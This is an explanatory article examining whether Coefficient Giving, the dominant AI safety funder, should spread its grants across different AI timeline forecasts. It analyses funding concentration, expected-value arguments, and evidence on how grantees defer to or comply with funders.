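# Dominant funders' influence on field beliefs as a reason to spread bets across AI forecasts

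## The argument and its premises

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, disagree about how soon AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. This disagreement affects which projects are worth funding, because a project that would help a great deal if the change comes in 2040 may be useless if it comes in 2028. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, funds a large share of the field's work. Some critics of concentrated funding argue that a funder of this size shifts the field's expectations through what it chooses to support, and that it should therefore fund projects suited to several forecasts of AI progress, even when it thinks one forecast is best.

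Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it operated for most of that time "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", a foundation with no staff of its own. Good Ventures still provides most of the money. Other donors contributed a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that the organisation directed in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation has made AI safety grants since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released, and also funds global health, farm animal welfare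 and other causes.

### How to read an AI timeline

A person's AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a specified level. That level is often "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters define their milestones differently, so a date means little without the definition.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution for the arrival of an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord examines the early-2026 version in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. The most likely single year, the mode, was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median was 2030, with half the probability before that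 date and half after it. The middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Someone who hears only "2030" will probably picture a window of a year or two on either side and miss most of what Kokotajlo believes. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. So even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early, left about a one in four chance that the milestone would come after January 2037. Someone else with the same median could be almost certain of the years around 2030 and see no point in work that matures in 2040.

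Confusing one summary number with another also causes problems. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, complained that newspapers had compared its old mode with its newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030.

Median forecasts can also change substantially before a project finishes. The group reconstructs Kokotajlo's median as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022, a shift that happened within the length of a five-year doctorate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the date about a year and a half earlier. The project's August update moved it slightly earlier again, this time on the explicit assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

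Other informed people's forecasts differ from his by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts in April and May 2026. The milestone was a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. This milestone differs from his, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of twenty years.

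### Bets on a forecast

A bet on a forecast is a grant that is useful mainly if transformative AI arrives within a particular span of years. For example, a team might want two years of money to test current models for dangerous behaviour. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, it will probably resemble the models the team studied, and the results will still be relevant. If it arrives in 2045, different companies may be building different systems, and much of the work will be out of date. By contrast, a doctoral programme produces no graduates for about five years, and they need several more to build a research field. It is therefore worth very little if AI arrives in 2029 and perhaps a great deal if it arrives in 2045.

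The length of a grant is a poor guide to when its benefits will come. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Either grant could fund something that lasts long after the money runs out.

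The training programme now called MATS is a clearer case of a slow payoff. It was a student side project when Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder convinced in 2019 that transformative AI would arrive by 2022 would have had little reason to make that grant.

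Many grants depend very little on when transformative AI arrives. The same head of grantmaking at Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if timelines are long. One team there plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others "hedge across different possible timelines". The dispute over spreading bets therefore concerns the part of the budget where the arrival date changes how projects rank. Nobody can tell how large that part is from a list of grants.

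### Expected value and the case for a single bet

The expected value of a grant is the sum of its values in each possible future, each multiplied by the probability of that future. The numbers below are invented and are in units of good done per million dollars.

| Grant | AI within five years | AI later | Expected value if "within five years" has a 50% chance | Expected value if it has a 20% chance |
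|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year project | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| New research field | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |

The 50% column is close to Kokotajlo's distribution at the start of 2026. The 20% column matches the odds Ord gives in Forethought's essay for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The two grants tie at 37.5%. The two-year project is better at higher probabilities, and the research field is better at lower ones.

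If returns are constant, so that the hundredth million buys as much as the first, a funder who believes the 50% column loses two units for every million it moves from the two-year project to the research field. Any split does worse than putting everything on the project, even though the funder thinks AI is as likely as not to come later. The calculation already includes the funder's uncertainty about the date, so that uncertainty alone is not a reason to divide the budget.

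*The one charity theorem* is a short proof of the general point. Let $u$ be the total good done, varying smoothly with the amounts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that $n$ charities receive. For a small gift $X$,

$$u(X) \approx u(0) + \nabla u \cdot X,$$

so each dollar to charity $i$ adds $\partial u / \partial x_i$, and the donor does best by giving everything to the charity for which that number is largest. The proof depends on the gift being small. Someone giving $500 does not change what the next dollar achieves. A funder on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a single year very likely does.

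Investors diversify even when one asset has the highest expected return, because they can be ruined. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* rejects the analogy with philanthropy because philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. He allows that there can be other reasons to split donations in realistic cases. The argument about dominant funders gives one such reason, which doesn't depend on risk aversion.

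### The five premises

The table includes only direct value, the expected good that the funded work does itself. A grant may also have a field effect, which is a change in the beliefs and make-up of the whole field. If a funder's choices lead a hundred researchers to expect AI in 2030, that expectation influences what they study, whom they hire and what they tell governments. The argument for spreading bets starts from the table's omission of these effects.

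1. One funder supplies a large share of the money for AI safety.
2. Its money changes what researchers say and believe about when AI will arrive.
3. Its money decides which organisations survive.
4. A field made uniform in this way makes worse judgements, and direct value leaves out that cost.
5. Spreading the funder's bets across several AI timelines reduces the cost by more than it loses in direct value.

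Conclusion: the funder should spread its bets across forecasts, whatever their direct expected value.

The first premise is the easiest to check. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at $400 million, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. But the argument requires slightly more than a large share of funding. The funder must be dominant, meaning that most grantees could not replace its money from other sources if it withdrew. If three other foundations were ready to step in, a researcher could safely ignore the largest funder's opinions.

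Premise 2 covers both compliance and deference. Researchers comply when they shorten the timeline in a grant proposal to please the funder but keep their private estimate. Deference means changing that estimate because they think the funder has looked into the question more than they have. This may be sensible for the individual, which makes deference harder to object to and probably harder to notice.

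Premise 3 describes a selection effect, which requires no one to change their mind. For example, five of ten organisations might expect AI soon and the other five expect it late. If the funder renews only the first five and the others close, the field's average timeline shortens. Premises 2 and 3 are alternative ways for the field to become uniform, so the argument works if either holds strongly enough, but it also requires all three of the other premises.

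The worry in premise 4 is epistemic monoculture, where people share a view because of a common cause other than the evidence, so that when one is wrong, the rest are too. Agreement alone is not the harm. Chemists, for example, agree about the periodic table because the evidence is overwhelming.

Premise 5 is a claim about quantities, and a person could grant the first four and still reject it. Take a budget of $100 million and the 50% column again. Let $s$ be the share that goes to the research field, the funder's second choice. Direct value is then $600 - 200s$, so moving 30% of the budget costs 60 units. Write $F(s)$ for the value of the field effect. Premise 5 holds if, for some share $s$ between 0 and 1,

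$$F(s) - F(0) > 200s.$$

The shape of $F$ matters as well as its size. If $F$ rose in a straight line, total value would be a straight line too, and it would be best to put everything on the first bet or everything on the second. Putting everything on the second would only replace one uniform field with another. A split is best only if the first money spent on an unfashionable forecast does most of the good, perhaps because one well-funded group of dissenters can keep the objections in circulation. Premise 5 also assumes that spreading the money spreads the beliefs, which could fail if researchers can still tell which forecast the funder favours and lean towards it.

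A small donor can accept premises 1 to 4 without splitting their gift. The gift is too small to change the slope of $F$, so they should give all of it to whichever option adds the most, counting the field effect. That may well be the option the big funder neglects.

### Two other reasons to split a budget

People often defend a divided portfolio for reasons unrelated to what researchers believe, most commonly diminishing returns. The best two-year projects get funded first, later ones are weaker, and at some point the next million does more good in a doctoral programme. Coefficient Giving describes its traditional method as an attempt to equalise marginal returns in this way. This argument concerns only direct value, and it would hold even if grants had no influence on anyone's opinions. A billion-dollar budget almost certainly does meet diminishing returns, so a funder may back several timelines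 for this reason alone, and its doing so is no sign that it accepts premises 2 to 5.

Another reason Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews is moral uncertainty. It doubts that any common scale exists for comparing, say, animal suffering with human deaths. Disagreements about AI timelines do not raise that difficulty. Two people who expect AI in 2029 and 2045 can agree completely about what matters and measure every grant in the same units, and events will eventually show whose forecast was closer.

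### What "whatever their direct expected value" can mean

The last clause of the conclusion has two readings. The modest reading is that the funder must count field effects as well as direct expected value, so a bet that looks second-best on direct value may be best overall. The strong reading is that field effects override direct value, so the funder should spread its bets however much good it gives up by doing so.

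Only the modest reading fits expected-value reasoning. A field effect is one term in a sum, and a large enough difference in the other term will outweigh it. Suppose the research field in the table were worth 0.04 units per million instead of 4. Moving 30% of the budget would then lose about 179 units instead of 60, and a gain from better collective judgement that made up for a loss of 60 might fall well short of 179. Premise 5 compares a gain with a loss, so it cannot support a conclusion that holds however large the loss is. The strong reading requires a different kind of principle, for instance that no private funder has the right to decide what a research field believes. That may be a respectable view, but it does not follow from the five premises.

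## How much of the money comes from one funder

Premise 1 is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but several of the numbers are guesses. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, compiles the fullest public set in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The edition of 1 November 2026 puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 donations at $409 million, slightly above the earlier figure of $400 million. Dividing each row of its table by the column total gives these shares, rounded to the nearest percent:

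| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |

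Coefficient Giving's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' giving is growing faster. Together they gave $157 million in 2025 and may give $852 million in 2026. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

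$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The Herfindahl index $H$ is the sum of the funders' squared shares. It equals 1 when one funder gives everything and $1/n$ when $n$ funders give equal amounts, so $1/H$ is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. For the listed funders, $H$ is 0.54 in 2025 and 0.33 in 2026, the same as for 1.8 and 3 equal funders. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when $H$ is above 0.18. Coefficient Giving's squared share alone is 0.29 in 2026, so dividing the rest of the money among more funders could not bring the field below 0.18.

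Some critics of concentrated funding claim, roughly correctly, that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder of AI safety. In 2025, Longview was the only listed funder to give more than a tenth as much. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation may give a quarter as much, Longview a fifth, and Macroscopic and Astralis exactly a tenth each. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview would together supply more than half of the money that doesn't come from Coefficient Giving, so counting funders makes alternative funding look scarcer than it is.

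### The $1 billion estimate

The 2026 shares depend heavily on the $1 billion figure, which the bulletin's summer edition took from Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Muehlhauser, who runs an AI grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May that the organization expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, plus more from dozens of donors it advises. A Coefficient Giving job advertisement gives the same round number for AI and biosecurity together, which would leave less for AI.

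Newer figures fit Muehlhauser's version better. In September, Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It counts biosecurity separately. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Outsiders can't yet check this against a list of grants. The public lists that the bulletin draws on show only about $287 million for 2026. They omit, for instance, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

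The amount committed in a year also differs from the amount spent that year. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total almost $300 million, and the Redwood grant covers two years and the Epoch grant three. Counting the money when grantees spend it would probably give Coefficient Giving a smaller share in 2026 and a larger one in 2027.

Coefficient Giving's leaders did not foresee the increase. Its chief executive wrote in the March letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because it might focus on starting organisations that could absorb more money later. Six months later, its AI giving was on track to almost triple.

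### Errors in the other rows

The figures for the second-largest funder, Longview, are even less reliable. The summer edition estimated Longview's giving at $350 million by doubling the half-year rise in a running total on its website. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The revision made little difference to Coefficient Giving's expected 2026 share, which the summer table put at 56%.

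The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from the more than $130 million in grants it was finalising in June. By November the foundation had not published a list of these grants. The programme behind them also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, which not everyone would call AI safety. Without the foundation's row, Coefficient Giving's share of expected 2026 giving would be 62%.

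In the 2025 column, Coefficient Giving's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting only the AI fund and assigning Astralis $30 million for 2025 would lower Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 63%. Including Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants would raise its share again.

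Some of the money appears twice. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants, is in the table as a funder but received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, is providing $29 million of the SFF's main 2026 round and was to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that relies on part-time evaluators. Counting those two sums as his raises the share to about 56%. But influence depends on who chooses the grants, and people outside Coefficient Giving evaluate applications to both funds, so a project that its staff reject can still seek Moskovitz's money there.

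None of these corrections takes Coefficient Giving below half of the listed money in either year. A different definition of the total can.

### Choosing the denominator

The table covers 13 funders, but Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much larger philanthropic total. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450–750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 would be only 22–37% of that total.

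That is hard to reconcile with other evidence from the same year. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd (2024), who had just helped to allocate an SFF round, put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic funding at over 50%. In 2024 the SFF gave $41 million, Longview less than $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, about $6 million. With Coefficient Giving's $168 million, the total is less than $250 million. Either donors missing from these lists gave at least another $200 million, or the comparison with climate uses a much wider definition of AI safety than the $168 million figure does. The second seems more likely. The post was an appeal for new donors and gives no breakdown of its estimate, so the listed totals are probably a better guide to what a typical grantee could apply for.

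Another reply to the critics is that Coefficient Giving funds a smaller share of technical safety research than people assume, since much of its money goes to policy and to training newcomers. This was a good point in 2023, when Coefficient Giving had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical safety, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. It was still reasonable in 2024, when the funder's technical grants came to $46 million by its own count, hardly more than the SFF gave for all purposes.

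Coefficient Giving's technical total then rose to $157 million in 2025, as much as the other funders in the table gave for all purposes that year. Even if those funders had spent everything on technical research, Coefficient Giving would have supplied half of the listed money for it. Its actual share was higher because the other funders also funded policy and training. The reply is now out of date as a claim about philanthropy.

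It may still be true of technical research as a whole, because AI companies and governments pay for much of it. The bulletin's table leaves out such money, including computing time that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. No reliable total exists for what the companies spend on their own safety teams. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures' share of tracked AI safety funding from any source at 30–40%, but bases this on about $336 million since 2017, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone.

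A rough calculation is more useful. Add $X$ million of company and government money to the expected 2026 total, and Coefficient Giving's share becomes

$$\frac{1000}{1852 + X}.$$

Coefficient Giving's share drops below half once $X$ passes $148 million. Employing 150 safety researchers across all the AI companies, at a cost of $1 million each, would exceed that, and Coefficient Giving itself says safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year. So on the widest definition, it almost certainly supplies less than half of the money. For its share to fall below a quarter, $X$ would have to exceed about $2.1 billion, and we can't tell from the public figures whether it does.

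The right total depends on the premise. A nonprofit that loses its main grant cannot replace it with the money companies spend on their own staff, so the total for that question should include only philanthropy and whatever governments offer outside researchers. Company budgets do matter for premise 2, which is about what the whole field believes, because company researchers are a large part of the field. Their salaries do not depend on Coefficient Giving, which limits how far its grants can change the average opinion, although their employers can influence them too.

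### How much grantees depend on their largest funder

Premise 1 requires dominance as well as a large share. If Coefficient Giving had withdrawn in 2025, the other listed funders would have needed to give 3.6 times as much as they did to fill the gap. In 2026 they would need to give a little more than twice as much. That is still a large increase, so the 2026 totals support the premise, though less strongly than the 2025 totals did.

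Muehlhauser describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but lack people to vet the projects. If so, a rejected applicant may struggle to find anyone with the time to approve a grant. Some of those philanthropists rely on Coefficient Giving for advice, so its judgement affects more money than its own row shows.

Market share also doesn't show how the money is distributed. Two fields could each have ten organisations of equal size and one funder that supplies half the money. In the first field, every organisation gets half its income from that funder. In the second, five organisations get all their income from it and the other five get none. All ten organisations in the first field have a reason to stay on good terms with the funder, so they are more likely to comply with it. In the second, the five it doesn't fund can disagree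 freely, but the five it does fund could close if it changed its mind.

The average, at least, follows from the funder's share. *Funding Diversification for Mid-Large EA Organizations* makes this point about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. If grantee $i$ has income $T_i$ and receives a fraction $d_i$ of it from the funder, then

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i T_i}{\sum_i T_i} = S,$$

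where $S$ is the funder's share of all the money that grantees receive. By the post's count, the organisation then called Open Philanthropy supplied 89% of the movement's funding across all causes in 2023. The average grantee, weighted by budget, therefore had to be 89% dependent on it unless grantees raised money outside the movement. A small group can escape the average, but the largest ones mostly can't, because they make up so much of it.

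The amount of money available from other donors also limits how many AI safety groups can diversify their funding. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from a single source, according to its 2025 appeal. For a group to get at most half its budget from Coefficient Giving, other donors must at least match what Coefficient Giving gives. The $157 million from other listed funders in 2025 could therefore keep grantees with combined budgets of at most $314 million within that limit, or 55% of the $566 million total. Using the 2026 estimates, the maximum rises to 92%. The real proportion is lower because some of the other donors' money goes to groups that receive nothing from Coefficient Giving.

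There is little direct evidence on individual grantees. Todd wrote that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often received 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". He is well placed to judge, but this is one person's estimate from late 2024, and he didn't list the organisations. The $25.6 million grant to BlueDot is 36% of the $71 million that its chief executive says it has raised in total. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the SFF among the research group's principal backers, but one donor could still have provided nearly all of the money.

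An organization can formally limit its reliance on a dominant funder, as GiveWell does by capping the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. But GiveWell can raise money from many members of the public, whereas Muehlhauser notes that AI safety grantees who try to diversify find money from other sources scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.

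Manifund's Trace database comes closest to the record needed to calculate how much each organisation depends on one funder. By November it covered $3.5 billion, more than 4,900 grants and over 800 funders. Manifund warns that some fund totals are its best guesses, and these lump sums do not show who received the money. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the seven smaller funders in the table, it can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Gaps like this would make grantees look more dependent on Coefficient Giving than they are, but Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants are missing from the public lists, which would make grantees look less dependent.

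An annual percentage also wouldn't show when grants come up for renewal. Redwood Research is presumably freer to disagree with its funder in the first year of its two-year grant than in the months before it reapplies.

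## How a funder changes what researchers say and believe

Suppose a researcher privately expects transformative AI around 2040, while the funder that pays most of her salary expects it around 2030. She then starts telling people 2035. Several explanations are possible, and some make premise 2 much more worrying than others do.

She may be complying while her private estimate is still 2040. She may have deferred, moving her estimate towards the funder's date without following the reasoning behind it. Or the funder's staff may have persuaded her. In that case, they published data on how quickly AI systems are taking over research work, she checked the data, and she would have changed her estimate just as much if a stranger had published them.

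Persuading researchers with good evidence does not harm a field. If the evidence turns out to be misleading, everyone it convinced will be wrong together, but any of them can inspect it and point out the flaw.

Deference is harder to judge, because it can make one person's forecast more accurate while making the group's forecasts less informative. A researcher is right to move her forecast toward the funder's if the funder knows more. But a government adviser who consults her and nine colleagues who did the same will think he has heard ten opinions, when he has mostly heard one. A mistake in the funder's reasoning also spreads to people who never saw the reasoning and so can't catch it.

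Much of this harm goes away if she explains where her number came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers model sentences such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", referring to Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Some people already do this. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and added that deferring to other experts did little to lengthen that estimate.

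A researcher who merely complies with a funder's view keeps their private estimate but states a different one, and other people may defer to the stated estimate. This can mislead the funder too. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which invited grant applications, opens by noting that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. Applicants who repeat this in a proposal may or may not believe it, so grantmakers who read fifty such proposals can't count each one as a confirmation.

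Someone could detect compliance by collecting the same people's timelines twice, once in grant proposals under their names and once anonymously. A gap between the two would be hard to explain any other way. Compliance should also fade when a grantee finds a different funder.

Anonymity won't separate deference from persuasion, since both change what people think. That would take an experiment in which some researchers see the funder's forecast without the reasons and others see the reasons without the funder's name. Any change in the first group's forecasts would be due to deference, and any change in the second's to persuasion. The two groups should also respond differently if a critic refutes a key step in the funder's argument. Researchers who were persuaded by it should revise their forecasts straight away, while those who deferred will probably wait for the funder to revise its own.

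Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI safety researchers. The available evidence is testimony, a couple of small surveys and the experience of other fields.

### What grantees report

Abraham Rowe's *On deference to funders* (2025) describes such deference as the default in effective altruism. Rowe has worked at charities inside and outside the movement, and found that those outside usually saw funders as useful third parties whose opinions on the work deserved little weight. He published the piece as an unfinished draft and asked readers to treat it as extremely low-confidence.

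Rowe's anecdotes include compliance as well as deference. In one, an organisation made a major change of strategy after about three sentences of written feedback from a funder, without a conversation with anyone. This could be either, depending on whether the staff came to believe in the new strategy. He also describes projects that everyone involved thought were a bad idea but carried out because the funder liked them, which is clearly compliance. Two people in leadership positions separately told him that they didn't fully grasp an argument, but had "updated heavily" towards the funder's position because the funder believed it and had thought about it a lot. That is deference by their own account, and Rowe says both decisions were highly consequential.

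He also argues that funders hear too little bad news. Grantees have an incentive to describe their work favourably, and with a funder as dominant as Open Philanthropy, everyone at an organisation could lose their jobs over one badly handled conversation. Grantees also avoid criticising other groups, because that looks like an attempt to undermine a competitor. He says that in animal welfare, senior staff at many organisations knew about persistent sexual harassment by certain individuals for several years before major funders did. A grantmaker in that field commented that a grantee had recently told her a programme wasn't working, and that she found this honesty refreshing because it was so rare.

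A dispute at Rethink Priorities, a research group partly funded by Open Philanthropy, shows how an organisation can filter bad news without anyone intending to deceive. Its policy required researchers to warn management before telling a main funder anything that implied the funder should seriously cut a department's funding. A former researcher publicly objected that praise needed no such warning. He had once taken half an hour to answer Open Philanthropy's request for his opinion of a grant, and said he might not have answered if he had known he needed to consult management first. The group's leaders replied that with about 40 researchers they had to prevent one person's opinion from being mistaken for the organisation's, and that funders had no influence on its research into which causes matter most. Both sides can be right, because a policy designed to avoid confusion can still make favourable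 opinions easier to send than unfavourable ones.

Rowe guesses that groups working on global catastrophic risks, which include most AI safety organisations, are more frank with funders than animal welfare or global health charities. If so, his examples overstate the problem for AI safety. Most of the examples are also anonymous, so readers can't check them, and none concerns an AI timeline.

### Power, respect and counting an opinion twice

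Several people who replied to Rowe thought he had the cause wrong. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, suggested that Open Philanthropy's power explains more of the behaviour than respect for its opinions. An organisation that relies on one funder has good reason to do what that funder approves of, even if it disagrees. A professional fundraiser agreed that the main cause was a lack of other funding, and considered heavy influence almost inevitable once a few funders supply 30–50% of an organisation's revenue.

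Nick Laing, who runs a charity that gets only a minority of its funding from effective altruists, found Rowe's stories scarcely believable. After seven years in charge, he could hardly think of a situation in which he would defer to a funder. This fits Gooen's explanation only loosely, because Laing's charity also began outside effective altruism and may simply have less regard for the movement's funders. Laing added that many large charities do "chase the money", moving into programmes they have little expertise in because grants are available. Such charities change their work for a funder without necessarily sharing its opinions.

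If power is the main cause, most of what Rowe saw is compliance, and researchers' private timelines might be largely unaffected. But a commenter called Jason explained how compliance may turn into belief. People who do something because a funder wants it are tempted to conclude that it was important all along, since that is more comfortable than admitting they did it for the money. For example, a researcher who takes a grant to prepare for AI by 2030 may come to believe that AI will arrive by then.

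Jason also pointed out that people can count a funder's opinion twice. They hear it indirectly, through the projects it pays for and the colleagues who discuss them, and then defer to it deliberately as well. The size of this error is easy to work out. Let $w$ be the weight the researcher means to give the funder's date. If indirect exposure has already moved her by the same fraction, the funder's total weight is

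$$1 - (1 - w)^2.$$

With $w = 0.3$, her estimate first drifts from 2040 to 2037 without her noticing, and then she deliberately moves it to about 2035. She meant to give the funder's forecast of 2030 a weight of 0.3, but its total weight is 0.51.

As a remedy, Jason suggested giving Open Philanthropy's opinions roughly no weight when forming one's own. That is correct if the funder's indirect influence already gives its opinions as much weight as they deserve. If they deserve more, because the funder has seen evidence that others haven't, some deliberate deference is still justified. But nobody can easily measure how much of their own view already came from the funder.

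Gooen also cautioned that beliefs that suit a funder may replace beliefs biased towards someone else, so removing the funder's influence wouldn't necessarily leave people thinking clearly. In AI safety, the AI companies are an obvious alternative source of bias. Buck Shlegeris, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, describes spending much of his time trying to persuade their staff, and accepts that such work can make people too friendly to the companies. He thinks it also has a large benefit, because well-informed listeners notice when he bluffs. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, so even for a researcher it supports, the funder is only one of the audiences whose opinion matters.

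### Whom people defer to about AI timelines

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could name themselves, meaning their own independent impression. According to *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), the two most common answers were "myself" and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer.

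The next group consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has since alleged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that mistaken views were "in effective control" at Open Philanthropy. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left these groups intact.

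The person respondents most often named as an outside authority worked for the field's largest funder. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's best-known report into an "Open Philanthropy cluster" because their views rested on similar assumptions, though they said they didn't mean the label as a substantive claim. These responses are the best direct evidence that a funder's staff influence timelines through deference.

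The survey is much weaker evidence that the funder's money caused this deference. Cotra had written a long and detailed public model of when transformative AI might arrive, and people might have deferred to her as readily if she had worked at a university. Respondents also deferred to Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky about as often as to Karnofsky, though neither controlled a large grant budget and both thought Cotra's dates were too late. They probably would not have done so if they were simply following the funder.

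The survey could also understate deference. The forums' users tend to admire independent thinking, and one reader suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. Another admitted that even a view he regarded as his own came largely from hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. Some respondents named less prominent people who may have been deferring to Cotra. But the 91 respondents were volunteers, and the people who decide what AI safety organisations work on may behave differently.

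The survey would have been far more useful if it had also asked respondents who paid their salaries. If Open Philanthropy's grantees deferred to its staff more than other respondents did, funding would look like a more important reason for the deference, although Open Philanthropy might also have chosen grantees who already agreed with it.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) is newer and covers people with more influence, but its organisers asked for forecasts and not for the sources of those forecasts. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy would arrive by 2033. Of all respondents, 22% gave at least even odds by 2030, and 73% did so by 2035.

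More than a quarter of these leaders thought the milestone more likely than not to come after 2035, so they had not all converged on one date, though their forecasts could still have been pulled in the same direction. A critic suggested that memos circulated to summit attendees had affected their answers on priorities. An organiser accepted that this had happened to some of them, but thought that many had completed the survey before reading the memos. A record of who had answered before reading the memos and who had answered after would have settled the question.

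### Malaria and biosecurity

Large funders in other fields have faced similar accusations. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008), in the *New York Times*, reported that Arata Kochi, head of malaria at the World Health Organization (WHO), had complained about the Gates Foundation in a memo to his director general in late 2007. The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or around $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year.

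Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked. According to Kochi, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so independent reviews of research proposals were becoming difficult to obtain. This would reduce criticism even if no scientist cared what the foundation thought. A reviewer might likewise criticize an AI forecast less if the forecaster was likely to review her next proposal.

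Kochi's main example was IPTi, a treatment in which babies receive an older malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Early studies found it cut malaria cases by about 25%, but each dose protected for only a month, resistance to the drug was growing, and the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions. Kochi said that when WHO staff raised doubts, the foundation and scientists it supported responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

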